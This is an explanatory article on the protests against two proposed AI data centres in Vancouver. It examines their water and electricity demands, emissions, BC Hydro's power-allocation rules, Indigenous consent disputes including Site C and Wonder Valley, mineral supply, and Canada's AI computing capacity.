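The protests began in a summer when residents were already under water restrictions. The region banned lawn watering in May under Stage 2 and moved to Stage 3 on 8 June. Under Stage 3, people could not fill or top up pools at home, or wash their cars there except for the windows, lights and plates. What's On Queer BC called the timing of the data centre proposals hypocritical.

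The main cause, as Global News also reported, was a pipe that was out of service. The First Narrows Crossing, which brings drinking water to Vancouver from reservoirs on the North Shore, had been shut since October 2025 while crews worked on a new supply tunnel. The region wanted to keep daily use below 1.4 billion litres so that firefighters would have enough water pressure. This was harder because the snowpack, which normally helps keep the reservoirs full, was below 15 per cent of its historical average, although the reservoirs were at typical levels in June.

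The crossing reopened and the region returned to Stage 2 on 16 July, according to Metro Vancouver's *First Narrows Crossing Back in Service, Stage 2 Water Restrictions in Effect*. Stage 3 had ended well before the October protest. Neither Vancouver AI data centre was running, so neither had contributed to the restrictions.

Regional water use peaked at 1.37 billion litres a day, which left 30 million litres to spare. At full size with conventional cooling towers, the two Vancouver sites would have taken up nearly a fifth of that margin, and probably more on the hottest days. If they had used 90 per cent less than the benchmark, they would have taken about 2 per cent. Even if the sites had used all 33 million litres remaining under Telus's own figures in three summer months, they would have needed about 370,000 litres a day, or just over 1 per cent of the margin.

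The protesters' argument about fairness is stronger than their argument about shortage. Metro Vancouver's Stage 3 rules for businesses covered lawns, gardens, fountains, pools and washing down surfaces, and its announcement listed no limit on industrial cooling. A data centre could apparently have kept using drinking water for cooling while its neighbours could not wash their cars. The rules exempt recycled water and rainwater, so Telus could have answered the complaint by committing to use only those sources during restrictions.

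### Has anyone checked the promise?

No independent assessment of the cooling design seems to have been published. The closest was the city's review of the Mount Pleasant application, which assessed only the pipes. Staff concluded that the building needed no new water main, based on household and firefighting flows that an engineering firm submitted in January 2025, eight months before the city received the plans. The developer did not provide detailed floor plans. When residents raised water use, staff replied in one sentence that the building by-law "sets requirements for recirculation of cooling water". Staff made heat recovery a condition of approval, but their draft conditions set no limit on water use.

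City councillor Lucy Maloney tried to fill this gap in July. Her motion, *Addressing the Risks of Digital Infrastructure* (Maloney, 2026), asked staff to work out how to require a third-party assessment of water use and other impacts before a data centre could get a rezoning or permit. It also asked for options to make operators disclose their water use every year. Together, these measures would have checked both the design and the finished building, since a cooling system can perform differently than advertised. Council voted the motion down (The Tyee, 2026).

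Premier David Eby replied that the water impact was a concern and that rules were in place for future data centres, according to a summary by the trade news site BTW Media, which did not specify the rules. He may have meant the province's new competition for power, but that rations electricity, not water, and BC Hydro confirmed to Phan Nay that Telus's first 85 MW was exempt.

Telus, which had promised to use 90 per cent less water, left both Vancouver projects in November. Westbank said it would continue with an unnamed new partner, according to Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner in Westbank's two Vancouver AI data centre*. The new partner may well keep the cooling design.

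## Where would the electricity come from, and at what cost to rivers and the climate?

Almost all the electricity BC Hydro generates comes from dams, so a data centre in Vancouver would affect the province's rivers mainly through the power it draws. It could also increase fossil fuel use elsewhere, because BC Hydro buys power from its neighbours when its reservoirs run low. Both effects depend on how much electricity the Telus plan would use.

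At full size, the plan would draw 150 MW. Running at full power all year, it would use 1,314 gigawatt-hours (GWh). According to BC Hydro's *2025/26 Annual Service Plan Report* (2026), the utility sold 58,371 GWh in the year to March 2026, about 56,800 GWh of it to customers in the province and the rest for export. Site C, its new dam on the Peace River in the northeast, can produce about 5,000 GWh a year.

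| | First phase, 85 MW | Full size, 150 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in a year | 745 GWh | 1,314 GWh |
| Share of BC Hydro's sales within the province | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Share of Site C's yearly output | 15% | 26% |
| Homes that use as much, at the BC Hydro average | 79,000 | 139,000 |

A 2 per cent rise in demand equals a quarter of a very large dam's output, though the percentage sounds smaller.

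Data centres run day and night, so the 400 MW on offer in the province's new competition for power would supply them with about 3,500 GWh a year, or 70 per cent of what the Site C dam produces. In January, Adrian Dix, the provincial energy minister, said that 400 MW was roughly 35 per cent of Site C's output, according to The Energy Mag's *British Columbia Opens 400MW Power Competition for AI Data Center Projects* (2026). His figure is about right when the dam runs at full power, which is a little over 1,100 MW, but it understates the data centres' share over a year because the river carries only enough water for the dam to average about half that.

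### How a grid built on dams meets new demand

A reservoir stores energy as water. It fills with melting snow in spring and early summer, and the operator releases the water through turbines when people need power, especially on cold winter days. When a large new customer connects, BC Hydro can at first release more water. That leaves less for later, so within a year or two the utility has to import more electricity or export less, unless it has added new supply.

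Weather affects this balance far more than any single customer does. A multi-year drought began in mid-2022, and imports helped make up the shortfall, according to Powerex (2025), BC Hydro's trading arm. The figures below come from BC Hydro's annual report.

| Year to March | Generated by BC Hydro's dams (GWh) | Imports (GWh) | Exports (GWh) | Balance (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48,065 | 1,120 | 7,099 | 5,979 exported |
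| 2023 | 46,137 | 3,988 | 5,621 | 1,633 exported |
| 2024 | 32,973 | 14,212 | 613 | 13,599 imported |
| 2025 | 40,860 | 9,082 | 726 | 8,356 imported |
| 2026 | 43,198 | 5,957 | 1,613 | 4,344 imported |

Between 2022 and 2024, the dams' yearly output fell by about 15,100 GWh, more than eleven times what the full Telus plan would use. In the worst year, net imports met about a quarter of the province's demand and cost $1.35 billion. Net imports have since fallen by two-thirds because of better water conditions and Site C. The full Telus plan would have raised last year's net imports by about 30 per cent.

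Powerex can buy electricity when it is cheap, keep water behind the dams, and sell when prices rise, so imports don't always mean a shortage. From the start of 2019 to November 2024, the province imported 16 per cent more electricity than it exported, but earned 35 per cent more from exports than it spent on imports, according to a Clean Energy Canada report cited by BOE Report. BC Hydro exported more than it imported in eight of the previous 15 years.

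BC Hydro needs new supply in the longer run, whether or not anyone builds data centres. It forecasts that demand will grow by about 20 per cent by 2030, and its *Powering Growth Plan* projects growth of about 50 per cent by 2050. A first round of contracts in 2024 secured about 5,000 GWh a year from ten wind and solar projects. A second, announced in May 2026, added 3,500 GWh from four wind projects, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). BC Hydro also expects its $1 billion conservation programme to save 2,200 GWh a year by 2030, considerably more than the Telus plan would use.

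Some of the other projects add power at peak times but little energy over a year. Upgrades at existing dams, including a sixth generating unit at Revelstoke, should provide more than 1,000 MW extra on a cold evening, but new turbines don't add water to the river. Daily Hive's *BC Hydro to build its first grid-scale battery storage facility* (2026) reported that the utility began seeking builders in August for the province's first large grid battery, which would also help at peak times but add little energy over a year. New transmission lines, such as one that will double capacity between Prince George and Terrace, carry power to where people want it.

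Timing weakens the case that new wind farms will cover the data centres. The second group of wind projects will start up between 2032 and October 2033, while Telus planned to open its Mount Pleasant building in 2026 and its downtown one in 2029. Other customers also want power. BC Hydro has signed a memorandum on supplying up to 600 MW, four times as much as the whole Telus plan, to Ksi Lisims LNG, a plant that would liquefy natural gas for export.

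### What "98 per cent renewable" means

Telus's promise of 98 per cent renewable power matches BC Hydro's description of the electricity it generates. The figure is an average over the whole system, so it can't be used to work out which power station will produce more when a new customer switches on.

Dams can't supply a new customer's extra power indefinitely, because rain and snow limit the water available to them. Until BC Hydro adds supply, much of the extra power has to come from stations elsewhere on the western grid that can raise their output, and these often burn gas. Most of the province's imports in the drought year to March 2024 came from the United States and Alberta, where fossil fuels generate much of the power, according to The Deep Dive's *BC Hydro Imports Record Quarter of Province's Power Amid Prolonged Drought* (2025). In a wet year the effect is similar but harder to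 see, because the new demand reduces BC Hydro's exports and a customer abroad may burn gas instead. The extra power can still be clean at times, such as when neighbours have surplus solar power at midday.

Burning natural gas releases about 0.18 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat. An efficient power station turns about half of that heat into electricity, so it emits about 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity, excluding leaks from wells and pipelines. If gas supplied only 2 per cent of the full plan's electricity, emissions would be roughly 9,500 tonnes a year, compared with roughly 473,000 tonnes if it supplied all of it. Emissions in the early years would probably fall well inside that range. They would move towards the lower end as wind farms opened, as long as the new demand led BC Hydro to build more of them than it otherwise would have.

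The Government of British Columbia makes a similar argument when it explains that it rations power to data centres because they can bring limited benefits compared with electrifying older industries such as oil and gas. A gas field that connects to the grid can cut emissions by no longer burning its own gas to run machinery, but clean power used by GPUs isn't available for this. The marchers may dislike this reasoning because it favours gas producers. It also relates to a worry raised by Chuck Wright, who marched in June and mentioned new gas export plants alongside soaring power demand. Those plants compete with data centres for electricity and don't supply any.

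BC Hydro has to supply 100 per cent clean electricity by 2030, but outsiders will find it harder to follow its progress. This year the utility dropped its clean electricity results from its annual report and will publish them only in a separate sustainability report (Waters, 2026, *BC Hydro scales back clean electricity reporting*).

### Could the waste heat make up for it?

Telus's second answer on climate was a promise to use recovered heat to warm the equivalent of 150,000 homes. In a company statement, chief executive Darren Entwistle said this heat would help lower energy costs and end up "eliminating the overall carbon footprint".

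The scheme relies on district heating, in which a central plant pipes hot water or steam to many buildings so that they don't need their own boilers. Telus told Daily Hive that it would use both the city's network in Mount Pleasant and Creative Energy's network downtown. A heat exchanger would transfer heat from the liquid that cools the chips to the network's water without mixing the two. This is more difficult downtown because the existing network carries steam, and the liquid leaves the chips well below boiling point. The operator would need heat pumps to raise the temperature, or new pipes for hot water.

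In terms of annual energy, heating 150,000 homes is possible, but the figure is generous. At full power, the two Vancouver buildings would give off about 1,100 GWh of heat a year, or 7.4 megawatt-hours per home, which is a believable amount for heating and hot water in a flat. However, the networks would have to use nearly all of that heat, even in August. The city's network is too small to take much of it, so almost all the rest would have to go to the downtown network. Connect CRE reports that Telus also spoke of cutting emissions from more than 50 million square feet of buildings, a rough indication of how many customers the scheme would need.

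Kieran McConnell, Creative Energy's president, told Phan Nay that the heat would "displace natural gas that's already being burned today", mainly in the boilers that run at peak times such as winter. He accepted that in "extreme scenarios" a conventional cooling system might have to remove the excess heat. Westbank part-owns Creative Energy, so McConnell's company has an interest in the project, but his point about gas is sound. A gas boiler turns about 80 per cent of its fuel's energy into useful heat, so each megawatt-hour of recovered heat saves about 0.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

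Whether Entwistle is right depends on which electricity one counts. If 2 per cent of the power came from gas, the two Vancouver buildings would cause about 8,000 tonnes of emissions a year, and using even a tenth of their heat in place of gas would save about three times that. If gas plants generated all the extra power, the emissions would be about 400,000 tonnes a year, and using all the heat would save only about 250,000.

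Creative Energy was already planning electric boilers, which helps Telus's case. Where waste heat replaced heat from those boilers, it would save roughly one megawatt-hour of electricity for each megawatt-hour of heat, so BC Hydro would need to find less new power.

### Gas-powered data centres in Alberta

Cruz's claim that AI is "directly creating the need for more oil and gas" fits two projects planned in Alberta much better than it fits Vancouver's, because their developers intend to burn gas for power. At Olds, Synapse plans to run its data centres on 1,400 MW of purpose-built gas-fired generation, which Vancity Lookout compares with Edmonton's electricity demand. At full output and the efficiency assumed above, the plant would emit about 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than nine times the worst case for the Telus plan. The developers of Wonder Valley, a larger complex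 in northern Alberta, also plan to burn gas.

Olds is one of many proposed projects. *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (The Canadian Press, 2026) cited a government document that put planned capacity at up to 20 gigawatts. Data centres of that capacity, running all year, would use about three times the electricity BC Hydro sells in British Columbia. Developers will surely drop many of the plans, but hydroelectric dams could supply only a fraction of them. Emissions will depend heavily on where the projects are built, and so far each province is deciding for itself. *Four provinces set different rules for data centres* (Friesen, 2026) reported that Alberta, British Columbia, Quebec and Ontario each have their own rules on grid access and power costs.

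### Who gets BC Hydro's power, and at what price

British Columbia used to require BC Hydro to connect any customer who met its conditions. In November 2025 the province passed Bill 31, which let it make an exception for data centres. Data centres of 10 MW or more must now compete for the 400 MW on offer, 300 MW of it for AI. Mines, gas export plants, sawmills and factories don't have to compete.

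Winning bidders face stricter terms than ordinary customers. They pay at least 10 per cent above the standard rate, and a higher bid improves their chances, according to BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026). No site can ask for more than 145 MW. Applicants must also be able to cut their demand on 24 hours' notice, the law firm BLG notes, and BC Hydro weighs cost, economic and community benefits, data sovereignty, benefits to First Nations and environmental benefits. For the year from February 2028, the limits fall by half, to 150 MW for AI and 50 MW for other data centres, with any power the other data centres leave unused going to AI.

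BC Hydro can award less than the full 400 MW. Winning only lets a project move on to the ordinary connection process and does not guarantee it power. According to BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections*, applicants were to learn the outcome in mid-September 2026, but the utility does not appear to have announced any awards since. It said beforehand that it might publish overall results but would keep individual bids private.

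These rules don't apply to most of the Telus plan, because the province exempted projects that had already signed a late-stage study agreement or paid a design deposit. BC Hydro told The Tyee that Telus would pay standard commercial or industrial rates for its first 85 MW but would have to compete for any more. The remaining 65 MW would take up more than a fifth of the AI allocation. At the 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour that large industrial customers paid on average last year, electricity for the first 85 MW would cost about $51 million a year, and exemption from the minimum premium would save Telus about $5 million a year.

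BC Hydro spokesperson Susie Rieder said households would not pay for any of this. The utility says that it and the province are taking a "managed and phased approach" to large new customers to protect affordability and reliability for residents. Its chief executive, Charlotte Mitha, has said that both could suffer if BC Hydro had to serve every request as it arrived.

Rieder's answer is nearly right for the first phase, but it overlooks that power from new stations often costs more than power from old dams. Site C cost $16 billion, almost double the 2014 estimate (Depner, 2026, *B.C. eyes new hydro dam project near Alberta border, minister says*). At roughly the 3.5 per cent interest that BC Hydro pays on its debt, that comes to about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, before running costs. If BC Hydro had to buy new power at that price and sell it to Telus at 6.8 cents, other customers would cover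 a gap of a little over $30 million a year. That would add about half a per cent to their bills, or $6 a year for an average home. Wind power may well cost less than power from Site C.

The gap would grow with each new data centre, and the minimum premium would cover only about a sixth of it. The competition may push prices higher, but nobody outside BC Hydro can check that while the bids are secret. City councillor Sean Orr also asked who would pay for upgrades to the grid. The rules for sharing those costs between BC Hydro and its largest customers date from 1991, and the utility planned to apply for new ones in May 2026.

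### The Peace River and the next dams

The Site C dam turned about 83 kilometres of the Peace River, along with stretches of its tributaries, into a reservoir. This flooded farmland and wildlife habitat in a valley where some Treaty 8 First Nations had fought the project. A large dam also blocks fish and changes a river's seasonal flow, since the operator holds back water in spring and releases it in winter. BC Hydro already ran two dams upstream, so the Peace was far from wild before Site C.

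Data centres in Vancouver didn't cause any of this. The province considered cancelling Site C after the 2017 election but decided that construction was too far along to stop. The dam was fully running by August 2025, nine months before Telus announced its plan. It is fairer to ask whether using up the dam's power will mean another dam is built sooner.

BC Hydro is studying two possible dam projects. Site E, about 60 kilometres from Site C on the same river, could produce roughly 3,000 GWh a year. A project on the Homathko River, 250 kilometres northwest of Vancouver, could have up to four dams and produce 4,500 GWh a year. The utility says it is at an early stage of exploration and has not committed to building either project. Provincial law still bans dams at both places, and Dix said the government would change it only enough to allow the studies, as Depner reported.

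AI is one of several reasons for the search. BC Hydro also points to population growth, electric cars and heating, and industry. In a press release carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026), critics of the province's climate policy mainly blame the switch to electric heating and transport. They cite a BC Hydro forecast that the oil and gas sector alone will need about 7,800 GWh more a year by 2050, six times what the full Telus plan would use.

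The Telus plan alone wouldn't justify a dam, though it would use 44 per cent of Site E's output. The province's wider ambitions give the protesters more reason to worry. If BC Hydro awarded all 400 MW in its first competition and the winners ran at full power, they would use about 500 GWh a year more than Site E could produce.

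## What do the data centres have to do with Indigenous rights and critical minerals?

The AI data centres stand on Indigenous territory. Much of British Columbia's electricity comes from dams that flooded First Nations' land, and the metals in the centres' chips and cables may come from mines on other Indigenous land. The protesters combine these issues in one accusation, but each needs a separate answer because a project can treat one First Nation fairly and wrong another hundreds of kilometres away.

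### What consent means in law

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets a standard of "free, prior and informed consent". Free means without pressure, prior means before the decision, and informed means with the relevant facts. Under article 32, which specifically mentions minerals and water, a government must consult in good faith to obtain this consent before it approves a project affecting Indigenous lands or resources. Canadian governments have generally said that the standard does not give nations a veto, while many Indigenous leaders say that consent means nothing without the right to refuse.

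Canadian courts mostly apply an older and weaker rule. The constitution protects Aboriginal and treaty rights, so federal and provincial governments must consult Indigenous peoples before making a decision that might harm those rights. How much they must consult depends on how strong the claim is and how serious the harm could be. If they have consulted properly, they can usually go ahead without Indigenous peoples' agreement.

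In November 2019, British Columbia's legislature unanimously passed the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act, or DRIPA. It requires the province to bring its laws into line with the UN Declaration over time (Depner, 2026, *First Nations leader says he's open to talks with Doerkson*). It also lets the province sign agreements that require a First Nation's consent for particular decisions. In 2021 David Eby, then attorney general, introduced a rule on how courts should read every provincial law in light of the Declaration (Narcity, *How B.C. backdowns on Indigenous law played out*).

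A mining dispute showed how much these promises could matter. Prospectors could register mineral claims online without anyone first consulting the First Nation whose territory the claims covered. The Gitxaała and Ehattesaht nations challenged this system, and in December 2025 the province's appeal court found it inconsistent with the Declaration. The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. premier says reconciliation won’t stop despite DRIPA suspensions* (2026) that Eby, by then premier, wrote to Indigenous leaders that the ruling created an "untenable degree of legal uncertainty" because people could now challenge any provincial law on the same ground.

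Eby first tried to amend the act. CFJC Today's *B.C. mulls plan to weaken DRIPA* (2026) reports that a confidential draft in March 2026 promised only "ongoing processes" to align "select" laws. Mondaq's *Where is BC going with the Declaration* adds that the draft would also have repealed the 2021 rule, and that First Nations had to sign non-disclosure agreements to see it. Eby then proposed suspending parts of the act. In an open letter, the First Nations Leadership Council (2026), which brings together the province's three main First Nations organisations, replied that no other part of society has to put its rights on hold. On 20 April the Office of the Premier and First Nations Leadership Council (2026) announced that the government would not amend or suspend the act that spring.

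The Conservatives won a provincial election in October. Their leader, Lorne Doerkson, had promised to repeal the act, saying it had failed (Powless, 2026, *B.C. could turn into 'battleground' without DRIPA as road map*). Experts said that the act did not threaten private property and could make development smoother (Waters, 2026, *B.C.’s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue*). Doerkson included repeal in his instructions to his new ministers (MacLeod, 2026, *Doerkson’s Mandate Letters Aim to Reverse NDP’s Actions*). Repeal was still a plan in late November, and Grand Chief Stewart Phillip of the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs warned that it would lead to legal battles (Joveski, 2026, *UBCIC Grand Chief warns of legal battles*).

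Repeal would remove the legal basis for consent agreements, but not the constitutional duty to consult. Robert Phillips of the First Nations Summit told Depner that more disputes would then end up in court. That seems likely, because nations would keep their constitutional rights but lose a way of negotiating over them.

### Did the nations in Vancouver agree?

Both Vancouver sites are on the unceded territory of the Musqueam, Squamish and Tsleil-Waututh nations, meaning land they never gave up by treaty. UBC's *Land Acknowledgement* describes the city this way. None of the three nations appears to have taken a public position on the two data centres, and it is unclear whether Telus, Westbank or the city consulted them.

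The protesters can therefore fairly say that nobody has shown the nations consented. But the same is true of most private buildings in Vancouver, and the law did not clearly require the city to ask. The duty to consult belongs to the federal and provincial governments. In 2012 the province's appeal court rejected a First Nation's argument that the city of Salmon Arm also had this duty before issuing a development permit.

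Vancouver has promised to do more than the law requires. In 2022 council adopted a strategy, written with the three nations, to implement the UN Declaration in the city. A councillor could reasonably ask what that strategy means for a building that would draw up to 100 MW.

The nations would not necessarily object, though. They are among the largest property developers in Vancouver, and the Squamish Nation chose Westbank as its original partner for Sen̓áḵw, a development of about 6,000 homes on its reserve land. That partnership suggests that protesters need to hear from the nations before speaking about their interests, although it isn't consent to a data centre elsewhere.

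### Flooded valleys

The argument about electricity is stronger, and the clearest wrong predates the Site C dam. When the province finished the W.A.C. Bennett Dam on the Peace River in 1967, its reservoir flooded the homelands of the Tsay Keh Dene and Kwadacha nations. Families lost homes, hunting grounds and travel routes without their consent. The dam is still one of BC Hydro's two largest sources of electricity.

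Site C, farther down the river, is in the area covered by Treaty 8, which First Nations began signing in 1899. The written treaty protects hunting, trapping and fishing, except on land that the government takes up for settlement, mining or other purposes. The government's negotiators reported promising that people would be as free to hunt and fish after the treaty as if they had never signed it.

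The Prophet River and West Moberly First Nations argued that a third dam on the Peace would break that promise. It would flood hunting and fishing grounds, graves and other cultural sites in a valley where two dams and years of industrial development had already left them much less land to use. They also objected that governments had approved the dam in 2014 without first deciding whether it would infringe the treaty. A joint federal and provincial review panel had found that the dam would significantly harm their traditional use of the land, and that some of the harm could not be mitigated.

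Two appeal courts rejected the challenges in early 2017. They held that the governments had consulted adequately, and that ministers did not have to rule on treaty rights before giving environmental approval. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case. The two nations then sued for breach of treaty, but in 2018 a judge refused to halt construction while the case went on. In 2019, a UN committee on racial discrimination urged Canada to stop work until it had the affected nations' consent, but the work continued. Prophet River settled in 2020 and West Moberly settled its claims about Site C in 2022, without any court deciding whether the dam broke the treaty.

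Other Treaty 8 nations, including McLeod Lake and Saulteau, had already signed agreements with BC Hydro that gave them benefits from Site C, so not all the affected nations fought the dam to the end. But a nation that signs after a government has approved a dam is negotiating over compensation and has lost the chance to give or refuse prior consent.

A 2021 ruling gives the protesters better support. A judge found that British Columbia had breached its treaty obligations to the Blueberry River First Nations by allowing too much industry across their territory. Gas wells, roads, logging and other projects had together left members unable to meaningfully exercise their rights. By then, about 85 per cent of the area they claimed was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance.

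None of this gives the flooded nations much legal say over a new data centre. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled on a similar case, in which BC Hydro had agreed to buy power from a 1950s hydroelectric project on the Nechako River. The local nations said nobody had ever consulted them about the project. The court decided that the duty to consult arises only if a new decision could cause new harm, and that a past wrong is not enough. A data centre that uses power from existing dams probably would not trigger the duty.

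The moral argument applies to every home and business that uses BC Hydro's power. A large new customer differs mainly because it can lead to the next dam or gas plant being built sooner. If BC Hydro decides to build Site E, which it is studying, the Treaty 8 nations will be able to demand consultation before it floods more of the valley.

### Sturgeon Lake and Wonder Valley

In Alberta, Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation is already fighting Wonder Valley, a $70-billion data centre complex that the investor Kevin O'Leary wants to build south of Grande Prairie, in Treaty 8 territory. Most reports put the complex's full size at 7.5 gigawatts, 50 times the Telus plan, but *O'Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* (MacPherson, 2026) gives nine. Sturgeon Lake has about 4,000 members, who hold traplines and treaty rights well beyond their reserve. Its chief, Sheldon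 Sunshine, spoke at the October rally in Edmonton.

The first of the nation's three court challenges concerns water. Alberta licensed the Municipal District of Greenview to take up to six million cubic metres a year from the Smoky River, according to *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new front* (Walker, 2026). Appel's report on the Edmonton rally puts the licence at 24 million cubic metres, but that appears to be what the completed project would need, according to Appel's earlier article, *O'Leary data centre faces setback in court* (2026).

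Six million cubic metres a year is about 16 million litres a day, two and a half times what the whole Telus plan would use with conventional cooling towers. The completed Wonder Valley project would need about 66 million litres a day because it would be enormous. Its water use per kilowatt-hour would be low, at about a fifth of the 1.8-litre benchmark.

Sturgeon Lake says Alberta had to consult it before issuing the licence. The province had decided in November 2024 that no consultation was necessary. According to the court record, the province didn't tell the nation, which obtained the decision only in January 2026, after a disclosure order. Walker also reports that in February 2025 the minister for Indigenous relations told the nation that nobody had applied for a licence, although Greenview had applied four days earlier.

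The nation first took its complaint to Alberta's Environmental Appeals Board, which dismissed it in April after finding that the nation was "not directly or adversely affected". The courts will apply a different test. In 2005, in another Treaty 8 case, the Supreme Court ruled that the government must consult when a decision might harm treaty rights. The threshold is low, so Sturgeon Lake only has to show that the withdrawals could plausibly affect its rights, not that they will damage the river. It has a reasonable chance of succeeding, especially since Alberta apparently made its decision before the nation knew the matter was being considered.

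*Kevin O'Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* (Weisberg, 2026) reports that the nation filed two more challenges in September and October. One contests Alberta's decision to exempt Wonder Valley from an environmental impact assessment. In its court application, the nation calls the decision "irrational" and procedurally unfair. In the other challenge, the nation says that Alberta chose the "lowest possible level" of consultation and gave it 15 working days to respond to the project plans.

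Alberta says data centres do not need environmental impact assessments. Legal experts told Weisberg that such assessments could prevent court battles. An assessment could also test Sunshine's concerns, including a claim that existing data centres have warmed their surroundings by several degrees. At full power, Wonder Valley would release at least 7.5 gigawatts of heat, and its gas plants could add about the same amount. How much that would warm the area depends on the design and the weather. Sunshine has asked the province and O'Leary to hand over the designs and technical reports so that the nation can assess them itself.

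On 13 August a judge refused the company's request to throw out the water challenge and would not let the company take part in the case, because Greenview holds the licence and the company's interest in it was, in Walker's account of the ruling, only "contingent and speculative". The company had given the court a 59-page agreement so heavily redacted that only five pages were readable. It has appealed and says it remains fully committed to the project.

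The court was due to hear the water case in December 2026. So far, no ruling has cancelled the licence or stopped Wonder Valley. If the nation won, the judge would most likely send the decision back to Alberta and order it to consult the nation. That could delay the project and give the nation bargaining power, but Alberta could still issue a new licence.

### Which minerals, and from where?

In an essay for the Indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival, Paik-Mander argues that AI is driving a new rush for land, water and minerals on Indigenous territory. Data centres need a wide range of metals. The table lists some of the main ones and what British Columbia contributes. All of them are on Canada's list of critical minerals.

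| Mineral | Main uses in and around a data centre | British Columbia's role |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Wiring inside chips, cables, transformers | Canada's largest producer, with several big mines but no smelter |
| Aluminium | Overhead power lines, heat sinks | A large smelter at Kitimat, which uses imported ore |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, some specialised chips | A refinery at Trail, which recovers it from zinc ore |
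| Gallium | Lasers in optical links, efficient power converters | Little or none |
| Silicon | Most of the chips themselves | Little or none |
| Rare earths | Magnets in hard drives and cooling fans | Deposits under study, but no working mine |

Copper is the province's most direct link to data centres. An older Microsoft data centre in Chicago used about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, a figure the mining industry often quotes. At that rate, the full Telus plan would need about 4,000 tonnes. Highland Valley, a mine near Kamloops on Nlaka'pamux territory, produces that much in about two weeks. New power lines and replacement servers would add to the total, but the plan alone wouldn't justify opening a mine.

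Nobody can also say whose land the copper would come from. British Columbia's mines ship their copper to smelters abroad, mainly in Asia, where it mixes with copper from other countries. The GPUs come from factories in Asia too. A Vancouver data centre could contain copper from Highland Valley, Chile or Congo, and its owner probably wouldn't know which.

Data centres still account for a fairly small share of world demand for most of these minerals. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that by 2030 they would need copper and silicon equal to about 2 per cent of current world demand, and gallium equal to more than 10 per cent of current supply. AI's share is smaller, since these estimates cover all data centres. Growth since then may have made these estimates too low, but electric cars, power grids and construction still use far more copper.

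Gallium and germanium are by-products, which further weakens the data centres' connection to new mines. Producers recover gallium mainly while refining aluminium ore, and China supplies nearly all of it. Trail gets much of its germanium from zinc ore mined at Red Dog in Alaska. NANA, an Indigenous corporation whose shareholders are Iñupiat, owns the land and earns royalties from the mine.

Aluminium has a worse history. The Kitimat smelter runs on power from the Nechako River project, which the Supreme Court considered in 2010. In 1952, officials gave Cheslatta families about two weeks to leave before the project's reservoir flooded their land. The case connects a power line in British Columbia to a specific injustice, although its link to AI is remote.

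Mining policy matters more to the protesters' case than the metal used in the two data centres. Governments cite demand for critical minerals, including from technology companies, as a reason to approve mines faster. In January 2026 the Association for Mineral Exploration, an industry group, urged Eby to repeal the parts of provincial law that require legislation and government actions to be consistent with the UN Declaration, according to JURIST's *Rights groups urge British Columbia to recommit to respecting Indigenous rights*. If the new government repeals them, First Nations will have less say over new mines, whatever their metal is used for.

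### First Nations as owners and partners

Many First Nations want to develop resources on terms they help set. The Assembly of First Nations' *BC Premier’s Move to Undermine First Nations Rights is Shameful* argues that consent allows development to proceed sustainably over generations, rather than blocking it. Recent projects give this argument some support.

First Nations own roughly half of each wind farm in BC Hydro's 2024 round of power contracts. Ownership gives them a steady income for decades, long after the construction jobs end. The 2025 law that made data centres compete for electricity also allowed First Nations to co-own the new transmission line between Prince George and Terrace. If AI companies need more power, these nations could earn money from supplying it.

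Power lines can also meet a basic local need. In northern Ontario, 24 First Nations own 51 per cent of the Wataynikaneyap line, which connects remote communities that used to rely on diesel generators. Some could not connect new houses because their generators had no spare capacity.

The Tŝilhqot'in Nation spent decades opposing the New Prosperity copper and gold mine near Teẑtan Biny, a lake of great cultural importance west of Williams Lake. Under a 2025 agreement with the province and the mining company Taseko, a trust for the nation received 22.5 per cent of the mineral rights, and no mine can go ahead without the nation's consent, which it might never give. The Tahltan Central Government has a different kind of agreement, which requires its consent for certain decisions about the Red Chris copper and gold mine in the northwest.

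Some First Nations are also investing in fossil fuels. The Nisga'a Nation is a partner in Ksi Lisims LNG, the planned gas export plant that BC Hydro may supply with electricity. The Nisga'a government sees the plant as a source of jobs and of income that it controls, while some neighbouring nations oppose it. People who oppose both fossil fuels and the overriding of Indigenous interests have to decide what position to take when a First Nation owns part of the project.

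The same differences are appearing over data centres. Woodland Cree First Nation, another Treaty 8 nation in northern Alberta, has backed plans for a data centre in its own territory. In British Columbia, *Welcome or Not?* (Watson, 2026) found residents asking questions about AI proposals from Terrace to Kamloops. Since benefits to First Nations count in BC Hydro's competition for power, developers now have a reason to offer partnerships before they bid. Any new partner that wanted more power for the Vancouver sites would probably have to bid too, and might then need to start talks with the three nations, as none are known to have taken place.

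## Does Canada need its own AI data centres, and who profits?

Whoever replaces Telus as Westbank's partner will also take over making the case for building the data centres. Supporters say Canada has fallen behind in AI computing and relies too heavily on other countries for it.

### The case for catching up

Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, based his case mainly on competition, saying in the Government of Canada announcement in May that "Canada cannot compete in the AI economy without the infrastructure to back it up." In the TELUS announcement, Darren Entwistle, then Telus's chief executive, cited the sold-out data centre in Rimouski as evidence of demand and said that Canadian companies, researchers and public institutions wanted AI computing without sending their data abroad.

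Selling out a small data centre in Rimouski doesn't show that Telus has enough customers to fill a huge one in British Columbia. Telus started in Rimouski with 500 GPUs, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back Telus’s AI data-centre expansion in B.C*, and its plan for British Columbia was 120 times as large. Telus's announcement quoted a chip supplier, a developer and three politicians in support of the plan, but no customers. Few of Vancouver's AI companies or researchers seem to have argued for it in public.

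Still, Canada is behind in computing power. Telus calls its Rimouski machine the country's fastest supercomputer, and BriefGlance's *Canada's AI Power Play* puts it 78th in the world. El Capitan, the American machine that led the 2025 ranking, was more than 75 times as fast. The ranking may overstate Canada's standing, because many of the largest AI clusters belong to American companies that don't submit them for ranking.

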